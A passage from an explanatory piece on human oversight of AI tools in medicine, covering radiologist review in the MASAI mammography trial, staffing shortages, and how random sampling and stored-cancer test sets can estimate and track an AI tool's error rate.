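According to a Medpage Today report republished by Medical Brief, Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, believes that a radiologist should make the final diagnosis in all cases, because a cancer missed by an algorithm would damage trust. This concern remains even if the figures are better without review. The nine women could later learn that their cancer had been visible and that nobody had looked, while the 13 women whose cancers were found by the extra reading would never know that they owed this to the tool.

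Health-system leaders answer such objections by pointing to staff shortages. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, who expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. A shortage makes each freed hour more valuable, though it does not make a tool more accurate. Sometimes the alternative to the tool is no examination, as it was for the young people in the diabetes trial, whereas women in a well-staffed screening programme would be examined without it.

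A shortage of radiologists also weakens the fallback, because fewer would be available to take over if the tool failed. The shortage is therefore a better argument for removing human review from some cases than for running a service with no spare radiologists.

### Sampling instead of reviewing everything

Reviewing every case corrects individual errors and shows how often the tool errs. If this leads to too few corrections to justify the time, a service can review only a random sample. It can still estimate the error rate, but errors in the other cases will go uncorrected.

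The rarer the errors, the more cases reviewers need to check. If they find no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. For example, if Utah's first 250 patients came to no serious harm, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%.

Detecting that a tool has become less accurate takes more cases. To have about an 80% chance of noticing that its error rate has doubled, a service needs a sample that would be expected to contain about nine errors at the original rate.

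| What the service checks | Usual error rate | Cases needed to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals that a physician would have questioned | 9% | About 100 |
| Stored mammograms with known cancer that the tool wrongly clears | 3% | About 300 |
| Cleared mammograms on which radiologists would find cancer | 0.015% | About 60,000 |

Utah's monthly samples could therefore show quite quickly whether physicians were disagreeing with the system more often. They would be much worse at finding rare, serious mistakes. If one renewal in 2,000 was dangerous and physicians checked 100 a month, they would find a dangerous one about every 20 months. The physicians in the pilot also judged each case from the information the system had gathered, so they could not know what it had failed to ask. For a few sampled patients, a physician should take the history from scratch.

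Random sampling hardly works for cleared mammograms. The service in the example would have to reread all 60,000 examinations it cleared that year to notice that missed cancers had doubled. The detection rate that ATMON monitors would not reveal the doubling either, because losing another nine cancers out of roughly 450 is well within chance variation, typically about 21 in either direction.

Testing the tool on women known to have cancer is much easier. The tool in the example clears 18 of 600 cancers, or 3%, so a service could run stored images of about 300 cancers through it before each software update and count how many it cleared. The set should include interval cancers as well as those found at screening, or it would contain only cancers that radiologists could see. Old images cannot reveal a problem with a new scanner, so the service would still need a small random sample of current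 examinations to catch gross failures.

The service could eventually count most of the 18 missed cancers, including those that radiologists would also have missed, by matching cleared women to later diagnoses in cancer registries. This would not require rereading any normal mammograms. However, the results arrive up to two years late, so the tool would have cleared about 120,000 women by the time they showed a problem.
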